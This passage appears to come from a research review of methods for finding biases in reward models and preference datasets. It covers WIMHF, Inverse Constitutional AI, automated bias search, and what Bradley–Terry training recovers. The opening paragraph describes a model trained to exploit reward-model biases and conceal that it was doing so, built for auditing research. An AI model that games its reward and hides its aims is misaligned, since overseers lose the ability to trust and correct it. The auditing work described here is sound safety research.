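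The largest blind test also used a policy, a language model that Anthropic researchers trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others can test their methods. Finding a hidden aim in a policy is a related problem, but success there wouldn't show that the same tools can find an unknown bias in a reward model.

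The most practical searches for unknown biases make little or no use of the network's internals. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose biases and refine them repeatedly. The method recovered known biases and also found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations from the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It then edits answers in both directions to test whether the score changes as an explanation predicts, and trains the explainer on the results. An explanation that passes has at least predicted the reward model's behaviour, which many of the feature labels in SARM failed to do.

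Such searches can find only biases that a language model proposes and that show up in the answers tested. Examining the internals is supposed to overcome this limit, but in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are adequate for serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Nadaf has proposed an experiment to test this for reward models. It would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the library to predict which quality a policy will exploit, and then train a policy to see whether that quality gets worse. Nadaf calls this the boldest test the library allows, but has not yet run it.

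## What's In My Human Feedback: reading the preferences in the training data

A reward model learns many of its biases from its training comparisons, so we can look for them in the data before training the model. Counting "https://" in the data would have exposed the bias against web addresses that Smith and Brinkmann found, but someone would have had to suspect that bias already to run the count. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes WIMHF, a method first released in October 2025 that searches preference data for patterns nobody has named in advance.

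What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF) separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators preferred. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, for example, the dataset can't show whether annotators prefer secular or traditional answers. WIMHF therefore first finds how the paired answers differ, then checks which differences predict the annotators' choices.

### From pairs to a coefficient

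An embedding model from OpenAI turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. WIMHF subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's:

d = e(answer A) − e(answer B)

A small sparse autoencoder, trained separately for each dataset, represents d as 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of some quality and negative when B does.

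GPT-5 then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes how the answers differ. It does this five times with different examples, and WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity, measured as a correlation on 300 other pairs. If even that correlation is not statistically significant, WIMHF drops the feature. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features remain. When Movva and colleagues used principal components instead of a sparse autoencoder, only 4.9 remained.

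The last step estimates each feature's relation to people's choices with a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × z + γ × difference in length)

Here z is the feature's value, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and β is its coefficient. The length term keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it is common in long answers.

One feature comes from Community Alignment, a dataset for which a single language model wrote four answers to each prompt with deliberately diverse values. These are three of the pairs in which the feature is present:

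| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outfits for a formal event | Suggests a classic black tuxedo | Suggests renting or buying second-hand, for sustainability |
| Building a website as a beginner | Starts with the site's purpose and audience | Starts with a web host that uses renewable energy |
| Why remote work is growing | Cites wellbeing and flexibility | Cites lower carbon emissions from commuting |

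The feature's description is "emphasizes environmental sustainability and eco-friendly options". Its average coefficient across annotators is −0.28, so an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that they choose A by e^−0.28, or about 0.76.

That understates the effect on pairs where the feature is active, because they make up only 13% of the total. If all the active values were the same size, each would be about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. The coefficient would then give A a win rate of about 32% when A stresses sustainability and 68% when B does. Movva and colleagues estimate this gap at 34 percentage points for responses of equal length.

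Movva and colleagues think that annotators rejected these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. This fits one annotator's written explanation, which the annotator used to praise an answer about a Barcelona restaurant for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients. The description and coefficient alone could suggest that the annotators didn't care about the environment, but 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. If the annotators' individual coefficients follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, about one in ten favoured the greener answers.

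### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, Reddit votes from Stanford Human Preferences, PRISM (conversations on contested topics with people from many countries), PKU-SafeRLHF (comparisons about safety) and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

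For five of the datasets, *What's In My Human Feedback* compares predictions from the features with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. It measures both by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair that response A won above a random pair that response A lost, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
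| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for about four active features per pair. On HH-RLHF, however, the features miss most of what the reward model learned. All 1,536 embedding numbers together reach only 0.647 there, so most of the loss occurs before the sparse autoencoder is applied. Part of the reason is that WIMHF doesn't use the prompt. Letting the prompt and answer interact raised the 0.647 to 0.674.

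Movva and colleagues compared the descriptions with annotators' written explanations for 5,000 choices. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases. For four inactive features picked at random, the figure was 33.3%, so many of the descriptions are broad enough to match by chance.

In their work on CoCo, Wang and colleagues also tested WIMHF as a reward model in its own right.

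| | preference-700K, WIMHF | preference-700K, CoCo | Reddit, WIMHF | Reddit, CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.4% | 83.6% | 65.5% | 68.6% |
| Fidelity | 0.202 | 0.357 | 0.232 | 0.421 |
| Removing component flips verdict | 7.2% | 1.3% | 8.9% | 7.2% |

On Reddit, WIMHF achieves 83% of CoCo's gain over guessing, but only 31% on preference-700K. Its list of features for preference-700K therefore leaves out most of what people or judges rewarded there, and a reward model trained on that data could have strong preferences that aren't on the list. The comparison puts WIMHF at a disadvantage, though, because CoCo starts from a network already trained as a reward model, while WIMHF starts from general-purpose embeddings. Preference-700K also contains the kind of mathematics and programming questions that Movva and colleagues excluded. Wang and colleagues ran WIMHF only once per dataset,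 on different splits of the data.

WIMHF's higher flip rates probably come from its small number of active features. With only about four terms in the sum, removing one is more likely to change the answer.

A short list of features is easier to read, but it may also be incomplete. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features instead of 32 on Community Alignment, the number of distinct, well-described features rose from 24 to 72. So, as with SARM, the lack of a feature for some trait doesn't rule that trait out.

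### Formatting and refusals

Annotators in several datasets liked structured text. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 points at equal length. On Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of a list lowered it by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Annotators also differed most on this preference, and about 18% favoured prose. A developer could give prose to users who prefer it without also tailoring political content to them. Predictions improved slightly when Movva and colleagues fitted only the coefficient for this preference to each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations.

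The largest effect on LMArena was a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. In the pairs with the highest values of this feature, one answer declined a sexual, violent or otherwise toxic request and the other complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. There was also a 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual descriptions, and that effect remained after Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

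The refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. At lower values, the feature probably also responds to disclaimers or other cautious wording.

Other datasets reward the opposite behaviour. Answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points on HH-RLHF, and those that fulfilled harmful requests lost 34 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and the resulting reward model has to reconcile these preferences without anyone having decided which should take priority.

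### Flipping a thousand labels

Because each feature has a value for every pair, a developer can find the comparisons behind an unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the most extreme values of the refusal feature. SAFER's researchers had mostly used swaps to damage a reward model, but Movva and colleagues wanted to repair one. They then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the changed data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

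Accuracy on the safety section rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored far below chance because it had learned to give unsafe answers higher scores than safe ones. Changes in accuracy on the other sections, including mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

This is a large correction for so few labels, though unlike SARM's safety edit, it involved retraining the reward model. But 46.2% is still poor. ArmoRM scores 82.2% on the same section, so removing a bad signal from LMArena's data was not enough to make the model reliable there. Movva and colleagues didn't report whether the corrected model had begun to favour refusals of harmless requests, as OpenAI's human-data baseline did. They also trained no policy on it, so we don't know whether the bias would have moved elsewhere.

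The same labels also affect LMArena's ranking of chatbots. After the swaps, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, presumably because it had lost many comparisons by refusing.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) extends this kind of intervention with a pipeline for inspecting a preference dataset before training. Developers decide, concept by concept, which behaviours to let a model learn, and can change either the data or the reward accordingly. Reported uses include reducing unintended learning, strengthening safeguards and shaping a model's personality.

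### Compressing preferences into principles

An older method uses only written language. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. They reverse the process and look for the list that best reproduces judgements people have already made:

best list = the list c of at most n principles that maximises agreement(original choices, choices made using c)

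A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm subtracts each principle's wrong votes from its right ones and keeps the principles with the highest scores, provided they apply to at least 10% of pairs.

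In the best test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human choices in AlpacaEval to get preferences that a language model would be unlikely to guess. They extracted principles from 65 of the reversed pairs and had GPT-4o judge 65 new ones. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 66% of the time with the principles and 27% without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the verdicts depend on the judging model as well as the principles.

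The principles gave GPT-4o no advantage on the original choices because it already agreed with most people. High agreement in such a case is weak evidence that the principles are right, since GPT-4o might reach the same verdicts with any list.

Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. The principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched 57.1% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena (LMArena's former name) and 57.7% on PRISM. The principle of preferring neutrality over information matched 58.0% on PRISM but only 40.8% on Chatbot Arena. WIMHF also found that PRISM's annotators liked a neutral tone, which makes the finding more credible because the two methods are quite different.

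Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking ten preferences from each method on each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 preferences, 43 were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. The older method missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena and the penalty for sustainability, and it tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with specifics. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, when one regression included both sets of preferences, eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's principles remained significant and only four of WIMHF's features did, so a developer could reasonably run both methods.

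Neither method shows why people made their choices. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can fit people's choices even if nobody used it. Movva and colleagues make the same point about their features, and add that a model can learn a pattern whether or not that pattern caused the choices.

### Letting people correct the description

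The person who made a choice is better placed to say what it meant. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) puts a preference model's inferences into sentences and lets people correct them while the model is still learning.

The researchers first had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed the reasons into ten named dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth, action intensity and humour. For each dimension, a language model compared the options, and the researchers found the direction in an embedding space that best matched its judgements. They then represented a person's preferences as ten weights, θ, one for each dimension.

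After each choice, participants saw three inferences, such as "You aren't into action intensity". One group could confirm or remove each of them. Another could change its strength on a five-step scale, from preferring to skip something to loving it. A third group saw no inferences. The researchers averaged the feedback into a second set of weights, θ̄, and fitted the model with

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

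The middle term keeps the weights small, and the last term pulls them towards what the person said. A larger μ makes the corrections count more relative to the choices.

In the experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices held out from training.

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
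| Ten named dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing inferences, compared with no feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing their strength, compared with no feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as ten principal components, so making them readable did not visibly reduce accuracy. Corrections helped most after only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the model without corrections caught up, which suggests that corrections would add less to a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

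Participants who confirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the profile that included their feedback and rated its predictions as more accurate, but that profile was no better at predicting their held-out choices. People's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that the description is right.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived fifteen dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness, structure and, again, sustainability. These captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains. No participants tested them, so there is no evidence yet that people could correct a reward model for chatbots this way.

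### What a reward model learns from the same data

Even a perfect description of the preference data would not show what a reward model learns from it. From the three sustainability pairs, a reward model could learn to penalise either irrelevant material or any mention of the environment, because both rules pick the preferred answer every time. The two rules would give different results if a user asked how to cut household waste. WIMHF can't identify which rule a reward model has learned, but researchers could find out by having the trained model score answers to questions like that. Movva and colleagues raise this risk but don't run such a test.

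The standard training loss can also lose preferences that are in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry training recovers the preference probabilities in the data only if a single score per answer can produce them. Otherwise, it finds the closest probabilities that such scores can produce, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

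Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 80% to 20%, and the data contain equal numbers of each comparison. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although people had strong preferences. Even when scores can fit the data perfectly, they are guaranteed to match people's preferences only on the kinds of pairs that were compared, and a policy in training will produce other kinds.

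A reward model also inherits preferences from its base model, such as those for "love" and "freedom", and WIMHF can't find these by describing the comparisons. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model, or that model's relatives, higher than other reward models did, even when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in how ten reward models differ in ranking single words.
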